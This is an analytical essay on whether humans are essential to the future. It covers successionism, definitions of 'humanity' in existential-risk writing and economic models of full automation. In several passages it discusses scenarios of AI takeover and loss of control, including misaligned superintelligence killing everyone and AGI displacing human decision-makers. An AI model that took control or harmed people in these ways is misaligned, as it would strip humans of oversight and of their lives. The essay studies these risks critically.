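# Are humans essential to the future? What the claims rest on and how to test them

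## Four different claims that humans are essential

Asking whether humans are essential to the future means asking what, if anything, would be missing if artificial intelligence (AI) took over the work people now do and the decisions they make. Many warnings about AI are based on the assumption that humans are in some way essential to the long-run future. Successionists deny this and hold that AI should inherit the future, even if humans go extinct as a result. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, argued over these views, and Page called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life.

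Accounts of the argument differ. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark places it at a party in Napa Valley in 2015, while Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013. Musk gave his own version under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists because of that one insult. All of these accounts give Page's words second hand, so they are a safer guide to which disagreements the exchange could contain than to what Page privately believed.

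Part of the disagreement was about danger. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he thought Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough (Fortune, 2023). People who want the same future can disagree about that. Another part was about the standing of digital minds. In Tegmark's telling, Page meant by the insult that Musk ranked some life forms lower merely because they were made of silicon rather than carbon. Someone could fully accept that complaint, give digital minds the same moral weight as human ones, and still think that nothing could replace humans.

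Another claim is about what ought to happen. Tegmark described Page's outlook as the belief that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks quotes and rejects this view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Calling the step "natural" is a forecast, which doesn't support the judgement that it is desirable. Hendrycks adds that even someone who shares the judgement has little reason to hurry, because with slower development the hoped-for intergalactic utopia would lose a few galaxies a year at worst.

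Some of the disagreement may be about what will happen rather than what would be good. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), at first saw an unbridgeable gap in values between the two camps, then found that he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In one, robots and cyborgs with their own art and factional politics settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly. In another, an AI without consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. A person who expects the first will sound like Page and a person who expects the second like Musk, even if they have the same values. Alexander still finds a question of values that forecasts don't settle. If an alien fleet were coming to seize the Earth, he bets that even Page would side with the humans, however conscious and advanced the aliens were. He attributes this to rights to life,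 liberty and property rather than loyalty to a species.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Musk about the danger of AI but are closer to Page on what is valuable. They argue that AI on its present course will probably kill everyone, but they write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they care about minds in general and that humanity should some day build minds greater than its own. Musk may have changed his own view. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, reads him as no longer very concerned about human survival so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz also calls Musk an unreliable narrator, and that caution applies equally to Musk's account of the quarrel.

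### A humanist account and its older rivals

In a humanist account of AI risk, the danger is that humans would lose their lives, their control or their standing. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is one of the fullest such accounts. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from technology, but he wrote the essay in his own name.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Aguirre defines it, combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of top human experts. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people, and Aguirre points out that these can differ. An "obedient" system does what its user wants. A "sovereign" system acts on its own goals but in the broad interest of human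 wellbeing. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could have been, though people disagree about whose future that is.

Aguirre argues that companies are racing to build AGI because a machine with all three properties could replace workers wholesale. In his account, firms, armies and parties that use it outperform those that do not, so their rivals must delegate as well, until humans only approve what the system proposes. AGI can also design better versions of itself, which leads to superintelligence. At that stage, he argues, the idea of control no longer makes sense. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the two differ too much in speed and range of action for the rule to work. He concludes that the human era would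 be over, even if things went pleasantly. A world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be a good one for humans to live in, he writes, but "it wouldn't be our world".

He proposes to "close the gates" to AGI by capping the computation used to train and run AI, and to build controllable tools instead. He does not rule out going further one day, provided humanity as a whole deliberately decides to. The weakest part of his argument is probably the claim that control is impossible. It rests on analogies and on a principle from control theory (roughly, that a controller needs as many knobs as the controlled system has degrees of freedom), and Aguirre says only that it "approaches a mathematical fact".

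The essay is useful here because it does not treat humans as indispensable workers. Its warning depends on Aguirre's view that machines will be able to do without them. Political campaigns tend to blur such distinctions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate, contains 34 principles under five themes. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists keeping humans in charge alongside protecting the human experience and avoiding concentrated power, so a signatory could agree with one theme and doubt another.

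The idea that machines might succeed humans is much older than computers. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by the writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that humans were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that man would eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people as feeders, physicians and midwives. Until machines could reproduce, they would remain "entirely dependent upon man". The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately.

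If machines would treat people kindly because they depend on them, that reason disappears once machines can reproduce on their own, and Butler thought that people were themselves working towards that. Dependence also doesn't guarantee kindness while it lasts. People depend on farm animals, and although Butler cites the good treatment of cattle and sheep, Aguirre mentions factory farms when making the same comparison.

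In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described nearly the same mechanism as Butler but disagreed that humans should resist the succession. He granted that human culture still depended entirely on biological humans, but argued that machines took on a larger share of its upkeep each year. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass from machine to machine without human bodies or genes. Moravec described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but insisted that this was not oblivion.

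### What "essential" means

Butler and Moravec both say that humans are indispensable for now, and both say what would end it. That is already most of a definition. "Essential" looks like a plain property, as "tall" does, but it expresses a relation with three places: the thing in question, the outcome that needs it, and the substitutes on offer. A fourth place, the date, matters whenever technology is changing. Put together:

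*X is essential to outcome O, relative to a set of substitutes S and at date t, if nothing in S that is available at t would bring about O without X.*

In chess, whether humans are essential depends on the outcome, the substitute and the period. Alexander notes that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine playing alone. Today the human adds nothing. If the outcome is the strongest possible play and the substitute is an engine alone, then humans were essential during that decade and are not now. If the outcome is a match between two human players, humans are always essential, but only because the outcome is defined to include them. Larger claims can be true by definition in the same way, which is easy to miss. "A human future needs humans" is true, but it doesn't establish whether a human future is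 desirable.

A claim that humans are essential also needs to specify when. Moravec wrote in 1988 that the time was very near when virtually no essential human function would lack an artificial counterpart, and he expected machines to become as complex as humans within the next century. If he was right, humans could have been essential in 1988 but not a century later. The lack of a substitute today is weak evidence that there will never be one.

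Several statements that sound like "humans are essential" do not imply it. "Humans matter" means that they are moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake. A newborn child matters in this sense, although hardly any outcome in the wider world depends on her. Humans could also be valuable but replaceable, like a good translator at a firm with a hundred others to choose from. The fact that humans are in charge now leaves open whether anyone else could hold power, or hold it better. Being essential does not imply being in charge, either. The machines in Butler's letter cannot do without their human attendants, even though the attendants are not in charge.

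### The four claims

Filling in the places of the definition in different ways yields four claims that people make when they say that the future needs humans.

| Claim | What the future needs | For which outcome | Which substitutes fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Human work or human choices | The future runs at all, or takes the course it does | Machines and the institutions they operate |
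| Values | Guidance by values derived from human ones | The future is good | Values that AI systems reach from some other starting point |
| Presence | Human beings themselves | The future lacks nothing irreplaceable | Other minds, including digital ones |
| Authority | Decisions by humans | Those who decide the future are entitled to do so | Deciders who are wiser but have no such right |

The causal claim is the easiest to test with ordinary evidence. An economy, or a large enough part of one, that supplied, repaired and extended itself without people would refute the claim about human work. Butler's and Moravec's criterion of reproduction is still a good one, because a factory without workers still depends on human work if its parts come from human-run suppliers. Economic models can show which assumptions lead to such an economy, but not that the assumptions hold. Refuting the claim about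 human choices would take evidence that quite different decisions now lead to the same distant result, e.g. because competition gradually undoes whatever any generation decides. Aguirre rejects the claim about work but relies on the one about choices, since he thinks humanity can still decide not to build its replacement. Some optimists reverse the causal claim and argue that machines are essential to the future of Earth's life. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which collects arguments from speakers on AI risk, includes the argument that biological humans are too fragile for interstellar travel, while machines can hibernate and repair themselves.

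The values claim would fail if minds with no human inheritance tended to arrive at good values by themselves. According to the orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so intelligence alone does not guarantee good values. Evidence about what goals AI systems acquire in training is relevant, but present systems learn from human text and so cannot easily stand in for minds of another origin. Testing the claim also requires a definition of "good" that does not settle the answer in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares try to provide one that is wider than the tastes of twenty-first-century humans, and by it they would count strange alien civilisations as valuable. They still expect a hastily built superintelligence to fall short of this standard, because most possible minds would not care about a variety of flourishing lives.

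The way to test the presence claim is to try to describe a future without human beings in which nothing irreplaceable is missing. Alexander's conditions for accepting AI successors suggest that such a future would need consciousness, distinct individuals, and art, philosophy and curiosity that have survived ruthless optimisation. A discovery about consciousness could refute the presence claim if it rests on the belief that only humans can be conscious. But if the claim rests on the thought that humans are irreplaceable as the particular beings they are, the dispute is a matter for moral argument, because no laboratory result could refute it.

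The authority claim is that humans are entitled to decide even if they wouldn't decide best, so proof that an AI would govern better doesn't refute it. An opponent has to challenge the entitlement itself, and could argue that the right to rule depends on competence, that digital minds deserve a say if they are moral patients, or that humans have validly given the right away. The dispute of late 2026 over handing control to AI is partly about the third argument.

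### One sentence, four readings

The claim "if humans lose control, the future is lost" is vague even about what losing control means. Aguirre describes both humans giving control to AI and AI taking it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a third route, in which an ideology gains ground and humanity gives up setting its own goals. Butler imagined humans losing control to machines that rule kindly and still need people to maintain them.

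As a causal claim about work, the sentence is false of that world, where everything runs, partly because people keep it running. It is also false of Moravec's world, where everything runs without them. A reader might instead take it to mean that human choices would no longer steer events. That is true, but it is close to what "lose control" already means.

On the values reading, whether the future is lost depends on the machines' goals. Butler says little about these beyond describing the machines as calm and free from vice. If their goals descend from human ones and serve good ends, the future is not lost. Soares tells a parable in which it is lost, because an AI burns every human for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches. The sentence is true in that case, but the loss comes from the AI's goals. Human control would have been a way to keep those goals good, and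 a sovereign AI with good goals would also have prevented the loss.

The presence reading is false in Butler's world, where people live on and even improve. It may be true in Alexander's friendly galaxy, where humans might die out without violence. If humans are entitled to decide their future, the authority reading is true in Butler's world, however contented everyone is. Aguirre seems to mean this when he says that a comfortable world would not be ours. The authority reading would not hold if humanity had handed over control by the deliberate, common decision he allows for, because nothing would then have been taken from humans without their consent.

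The order of testing matters because "humans are essential" can be true in one sense and false in another, and people easily mistake support for one claim for support for another. The meaning of "human" needs settling first, because a claim that fails for *Homo sapiens* may hold for its altered descendants. It makes sense to test the causal claim next, starting with the economy, then governments and institutions, and finally the distant future. If states and firms still need people, people will keep a way to influence everything else. If they don't, human influence will depend on the values people have built into AI or on rights that others choose to respect. The values claim comes before the presence claim, since the clearest way to ask whether a future needs human beings is to imagine one that is good in every other respect. The authority claim comes last, because we can see whether any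 reason remains for humans to have the final say only after assuming a future that runs well, is good and has people in it.

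## Deciding who counts as human

Whether AI could end humanity depends partly on whether any AIs would belong to humanity. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have each written an influential definition of existential risk that allows humanity to outlive *Homo sapiens*, but they differ on what would count as humanity.

### Bostrom and Ord

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls a risk existential if a bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because the biological concept of a species probably doesn't track what we have reason to value. He argues that if people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans, the change need not be a catastrophe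 and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently ruling out such a change may itself be an existential catastrophe. A world of unmodified humans who could never change in this way might therefore count as a failure on his terms, even if they were content.

Ord's "humanity" could include beings other than humans, although his definition sounds narrower. *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the passage in which Ord explains this wording. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and without them nothing would push the world towards what is just. If we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", he writes, "humanity" should include them. To count as part of humanity, new beings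 must therefore come from us and be able to act on moral reasons.

An AI could be brilliant at planning but impossible to persuade with moral arguments. Bostrom's phrase would cover it, since it is intelligent and comes from Earth, at least if a machine can count as "life". Whether it would meet Ord's conditions depends on whether a moral agent must care about moral reasons or only understand them, which his remark leaves unclear. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes another test from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. A conscious AI that could suffer but could not reason about right and wrong might pass their test without meeting Ord's conditions.

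Convergence Analysis also considers a new intelligent species that evolves on Earth after humans die out. Bostrom's phrase literally includes such a species, but he wrote in 2009 that its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to say humanity "or its descendants". It rejects a definition based on all potential value in the universe, because extraterrestrials might create value without us. It accepts that, as a result, an "existential catastrophe" might in theory not be bad at all.

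### What kind of thing are we?

Bostrom and Ord are guided by what is worth preserving, while Andrea Sauchelli, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, asks what we are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), Sauchelli assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same entities, and compares two families of theories about what those entities are.

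According to animalism, we are organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*. Animalists disagree about whether the organism has to be alive, and so about whether a person ceases to exist at death or may still exist as a corpse. An organism can replace its parts and persist, provided its internal organisation is continuous enough.

According to the psychological approach, we are minds or selves. If machines kept a body alive after it had permanently lost memory and consciousness, the organism would still exist but the mind would not. Many people think that if surgeons moved their brain into another body and their mind went with it, they would have changed bodies. Psychological theories differ over which mental states matter, how many must carry over from day to day, whether they must form something like a life story, and what must connect them.

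Sauchelli argues that it is difficult for people who worry about AI to define "us" in a way that includes our distant descendants but excludes dangerous AIs. Suppose environmental damage changes our successors until biologists rightly call them a new species, but they still speak some of our languages, appreciate our culture and improve our technology. He suspects that at least some risk theorists would not call this our extinction. To include such successors, he defines a property, H. A being has H if it is *Homo sapiens* or another biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*, by ancestry and perhaps also by culture.

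H excludes digital AIs, but it doesn't fit easily with either family of theories. If we are minds, H is a property we happen to have and might survive losing. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biology, often expect that a person could survive as an upload, a mind transferred to a computer. Those who expect this cannot also define existential risk as a risk to beings with H, because an upload would not have H.

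An animalist, who holds that we are organisms, can replace *Homo sapiens* with H, which gives what Sauchelli calls "H-animalism". One worry is that H is an open-ended list of alternatives, which may be the wrong sort of property to determine our nature. Another worry comes from an imagined case. The environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts, though they may later return to biological bodies. An H-animalist has to say that humanity went extinct when they made the change, and Sauchelli suspects that many people concerned with existential risk would disagree.

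Whether an AI could be one of us then depends on which theory is true:

- If animalism or H-animalism is true, no non-biological AI can be one of us. An AI takeover that ended *Homo sapiens*, or all beings with H, would be our extinction.
- If we are minds, but the relevant mental states need a biological basis, only an AI with suitable living material could qualify. The AIs that people usually worry about have none.
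- If we are minds and functionalism is true (roughly, mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of), an AI with consciousness and the right continuing mental life may be one of us.

On the functionalist version, a world inhabited only by such AIs could still include us. Sauchelli imagines a pandemic that kills every *Homo sapiens* through no fault of the AIs. A functionalist could regard this as better for humanity than the same pandemic with no AIs left. The psychological approach can also add to the usual list of existential dangers. If our survival requires continuous memory, an event that broke the continuity of everyone's memory could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone's body survived.

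Sauchelli doubts that current AIs are part of humanity, because he is not convinced that the right kind of consciousness can exist in digital form. He adds that AIs might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

The functionalist result that "some AIs could be some of us" is a reason to think that our kind could continue, but not that a person killed by an AI would survive. Psychological continuity connects a person now with a person later. A successful upload would have it with someone alive today, but a newly trained AI would not continue anyone's memories or plans, even if it were conscious. It might be the same kind of thing as us, as a baby born next century will be, without any of us surviving in it. Sauchelli treats "us" as the sum of you, me and everyone else, which leaves open how newcomers join.

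### Are AIs our descendants?

Babies usually count as human because of their ancestry, and the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs can qualify the same way. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says that evolved things tend to be wary of coexisting rivals, even similar ones, but indulgent toward their descendants, even when those descendants are different from them. He insists that future AIs are literally our descendants.

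Hanson's definition comes from a general theory of Darwinian selection. Wherever selection can operate, it favours things that tend to cause similar things, with the same tendency, to exist later. Those later things are descendants, and inheritance through DNA is a special case. He argues that culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years, so people whose behaviour you influence can be your descendants even if they have none of your genes.

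Hanson accepts some odd consequences. If you kick pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, the later pebbles are technically your descendants, although friction soon ends the line. A computer virus is a descendant of its programmer, and a virus that can alter its own copies may start a longer line. A novel descends from its author, as do the novels it inspires. Hanson thinks some descendants deserve more support than others, and he favors those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, hurt other descendants least and can reproduce in a wide range of conditions. He expects advanced AIs to do well by this standard because they are inheriting nearly all the human culture they can absorb.

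Commenters on the essay object that descent in this sense doesn't matter morally. One says that people rarely care about descendants as such, and instead care about particular humans they have relationships with, and about humanity because of shared traits such as the capacity for human-like experience. Another says that Hanson has not explained why anyone should care about AI descendants, and that stretching the word "descendant" to cover both children and AIs doesn't transfer our preferences from one to the other.

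The pebble example suggests that the objection is right. If descent alone had moral weight, kicked pebbles would have some, which is hard to believe. Hanson distinguishes pebbles from worthier descendants by their other features, which he judges by how well they promote your influence on the universe. Someone who doesn't want that influence has no reason to adopt his standard. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, but that doesn't show that descent matters morally, just as calling digital life "natural" didn't show that it was desirable.

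But descent can still be useful evidence, because an AI that learned from human culture is more likely to share traits we care about than one that did not. Examining the AI itself would be a better test. Hanson's own list also gives a reason for caution, since one of its criteria is whether a descendant hurts our other descendants. An AI that killed our grandchildren would do poorly on that criterion, however much of our culture it had inherited.

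Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher whom Sauchelli discusses, excludes AIs by defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She suggests that it may matter to us that those who continue have human bodies. Sauchelli replies that kinship based on the human body needs a justification before it can guide important choices. Hanson's idea of kinship through culture needs one too.

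### Replaced or transformed

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) calls the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "terminal extinction". If the species also leaves no successors, that is "final extinction". In "normative extinction", there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and made paperclips forever, that would be both terminal and normative extinction, but not final extinction, because the AI would be a successor.

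Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two ways of getting successors. People might build autonomous AIs from scratch that displace humans, or they might turn themselves into posthumans by enhancing their bodies, merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres describes these posthumans as transformed versions of human beings, whereas the displacing AIs come from outside our evolutionary lineage. Hanson would dispute that last point, since he thinks lineages can run through culture.

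Torres objects to the term "successionism" because it covers only people who want AIs to inherit the world. A person can reject that future and still want posthumans to replace *Homo sapiens*. Readers who hear only about successionists may conclude that nobody else in Silicon Valley favours a future without our species. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who doesn't appear to be a successionist but has argued that "we" will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Another is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations, though he also says this carries risks.

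These examples show an interest in transforming humanity, but someone can have that interest without wanting the old species to disappear. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", in which posthumans and humans would live side by side, from a "replacement view", and concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Torres argues that coexistence is implausible because humans would be useless to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans could use. This forecast of how posthumans would behave can't show that everyone who wants them to exist also wants humans gone. But Torres is right that the word "successionism" leaves out people who want a transformed humanity to replace the present one.

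### Five futures

The table shows whether "humanity" would still exist under each definition if only one kind of being were left. The answers are for enhanced humans who have become a new biological species and AIs that are digital.

| Who counts as humanity | Unmodified humans | Enhanced humans | Uploaded minds | AIs raised in human culture | AIs with alien goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
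| Organisms with Sauchelli's H | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minds that need a biological basis | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minds on any basis | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the person's mental life continues | Perhaps, if conscious | Perhaps, if conscious |
| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, read literally |
| Ord: humans and moral agents they give rise to | Yes | Yes | Yes, if moral agents | Yes, if moral agents | Only if they respond to moral reasons |
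| Greaves and MacAskill: humans and descendants of comparable moral status | Yes | Yes | Yes, if their status is comparable | Yes, if their status is comparable | Yes, if their status is comparable |
| Hanson: descendants by general selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though perhaps unworthy ones |

For both kinds of AI, the answers range from a clear no to a clear yes. Two people could agree on every fact about AIs that outlived the last *Homo sapiens* and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct. In other cells, they would need more facts to decide, especially whether the AIs were conscious.

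The answer can be "yes" for a bad future, and even for an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's category of "flawed realization" covers futures in which civilisation reaches mature technology but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. He includes a world of machines without consciousness. AIs with alien goals would probably also qualify if they produced little of value. On this account, whether there is a catastrophe depends on what the successors are like, so better successors could avoid it even if no *Homo sapiens* were alive.

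### A broad premise and a narrow conclusion

Arguments about human extinction can go wrong by defining "humanity" broadly in the premise and narrowly in the conclusion. This mistake is easy to make when using estimates of how much future life extinction would prevent. Bostrom calculates that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future human lives of normal length if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years. He gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans throughout the accessible universe. If future minds run mainly on computers, the bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years, a hundred billion billion times as much.

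Almost all of the 10⁵⁴ years of life that could be lost to extinction would belong to software minds. An AI might build and run the computers they need after the last biological human had died, so the figure doesn't show that we must keep *Homo sapiens* alive. Bostrom doesn't need the largest figure to argue for reducing existential risk, since he thinks that 10¹⁶ lives are already enough. Anyone defending biological humans in particular should use the figures for biological humans and explain why digital lives would not make up for the loss.

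Bostrom seems to make a similar slip in his 2002 paper. He lists "badly programmed superintelligence" among the disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. But the machine is intelligent, comes from Earth and still exists at the end. The example fits the category only if "Earth-originating intelligent life" means humankind. Denying that a machine is alive would solve the problem, but it might also exclude the uploaded minds that Bostrom wants to include. The example fits better in his later category of flawed realization.

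Public statements can hide the same difference. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Most readers would take "extinction" to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*. Torres argues that some prominent signatories would not mind that outcome if worthy successors remained. The sentence is ambiguous about whose extinction it refers to, so it can't establish what they believe. But as Torres points out, two people who agree that we should avoid human extinction may mean different things by it, and one of them may be working to bring about what the other fears.

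Successionists can make the reverse mistake. They might argue that we should want our children to surpass us, and AIs are our children, so we should want AIs to surpass us. The first premise is plausible when "children" means sons and daughters, but the conclusion is about machines. A reader can catch either mistake by replacing "humanity" or "children" with its full definition at every step and checking whether each step is still believable.

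The causal claim needs the same check. If "humans" includes AIs raised in human culture, an economy staffed entirely by those AIs would still count as running on human work, so no evidence could show that it had stopped needing humans. The claim can be tested only if "humans" means biological people, with uploads and AIs counted among their possible substitutes.

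## Whether an automated economy would need people

The causal claim about work is that the future cannot run without human labour. A simple test is to imagine that every biological human stops working and ask what happens to production. Today it would collapse. Economists disagree about what would happen if AI and robots could do every job. It is easy to confuse whether people would still have work with whether production would depend on their doing it.

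### Comparative advantage

People might keep working even if machines were better at everything, because of comparative advantage, a principle from international trade theory. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if its opportunity cost, the value of the best other thing it could have done, is lower than other producers'. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at every task has a comparative advantage in something.

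*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by the economist Noah Smith on Noahpinion, gives an example. In an hour, a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI doctor produces five times as much value as the human doctor, but using the computing power for medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. If the computing power is used for engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200.

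The example works because computing power is scarce. Some readers objected that it will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and therefore the opportunity cost of using it for less valuable work. His argument requires a scarce resource that AI needs and humans don't. Computing power meets that condition, but energy and land do not, because humans need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed after motor vehicles arrived because the city land and human effort used to keep them had become more valuable elsewhere. Smith accepts that AI owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, and he favours limits on the land and energy that data centres may use.

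Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but humans' gain may be too small to live on. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) explains how this could happen. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. AGIs that can do any job would enormously increase the supply of labour. If factories, roads, land and energy don't grow to match, each extra worker adds less, and wages fall. When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting shortage of labour raises wages. With AGIs, wages could stay below subsistence if an AGI cost less to run than a human costs to feed.

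Barnett thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years, until technology approaches physical limits. He guesses, without a calculation, that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could then live on dividends, welfare or charity, so he isn't predicting starvation.

Even if Smith is right about wages, his argument doesn't show that people are essential. If the human doctor stayed at home, the economy in his example would lose $200 of its $2,200 and the engineering would continue. Her job shows that somebody gains from her work, which is much weaker than showing that production depends on it.

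### Weak links

The case that an automated economy would need people is stronger when tasks depend on each other. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and uses them to explain why someone whose desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s isn't 100 million times as productive.

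Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put weak links into a model of economic growth. It depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

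(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Cognitive work makes up roughly a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the economy would limit the gain.

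What happens in the long run depends on whether any human tasks remain:

- If machines can never do some tasks, e.g. 5% of them, people eventually receive nearly all income. Growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.
- If machines can do every task, the owners of capital eventually receive all income and growth explodes.
- If some human task always remains but the share of such tasks shrinks towards zero, both sides may keep a stable share. In the main simulation, capital's share settles at about 37%.

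When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to US private business since 1950, growth in all three cases looks the same for the next 75 years. Decades of modest growth would therefore be very little evidence about whether people are permanently essential. When they assume instead that the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

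The dates deserve little trust because the paper is a preliminary draft and its estimates of which tasks machines took over in the past come from asking ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lowest estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The point that a missing task can hold back everything else doesn't depend on these estimates, since it requires only that σ is below 1.

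Weak links can also raise the pay of people whose jobs machines have partly taken over. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. Jones notes in slides for a talk that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. He expects Uber drivers' wages to fall, because AI can take over everything they do.

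### When machines take over the last human task

Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work. People do a task X, and machines do the automated work A. Output is

Y = 2XA / (X + A)

This is a simple case of the weak-link model, with σ = 0.5 and equal weight on both kinds of work. People supply one unit of X, and their wage is the output one more unit of X would add, 2A² / (X + A)².

If there is one unit of each kind of work, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and labour's share of income is 50%. If A then rises to 100, output rises only to 1.98, and no amount of A could raise it above 2. But the wage rises to 1.96 and labour's share to 99%, because X is now the bottleneck and only people can supply it.

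Next, machines learn to do X as well. The table keeps A at 100 and adds machine work to the one unit of X that people do.

| Units of X from machines | Output | Wage | Labour's share | Output if people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% | 0 |
| 1 | 3.92 | 1.92 | 49% | 1.98 |
| 9 | 18.18 | 1.65 | 9.1% | 16.51 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 99.50 |

A bottleneck task makes people essential only while machines cannot do it. Before machines can do X, production stops if people stop working. Once machines supply 99 units of X, output without people falls from 100 to 99.5, which hardly anyone would notice.

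High wages are poor evidence that people are essential. When machines supply their first unit of X, the wage barely changes, even though production can already continue without people. High wages may even hasten the end of the bottleneck. That first unit of machine work nearly doubles output, so firms have the most reason to automate X when only people can do it.

The final wage of 0.5 is the same as at the start, when there was one unit of each kind of work. Workers have lost everything they gained from being the bottleneck. The economy is 100 times larger, and almost all of the increase goes to whoever owns the machines.

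### An economy that would not miss us

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens if machines can eventually do every kind of work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who, as he discloses, sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He assumes that:

- every kind of work, including physical and social work, takes only a finite amount of computing power to replicate
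- the total supply of computing power keeps growing without limit
- doubling every kind of work doubles output
- markets are competitive, and only computing power and human skill are scarce.

The first assumption is his definition of AGI. Machines could do all work, although doing so might not always be worth the cost.

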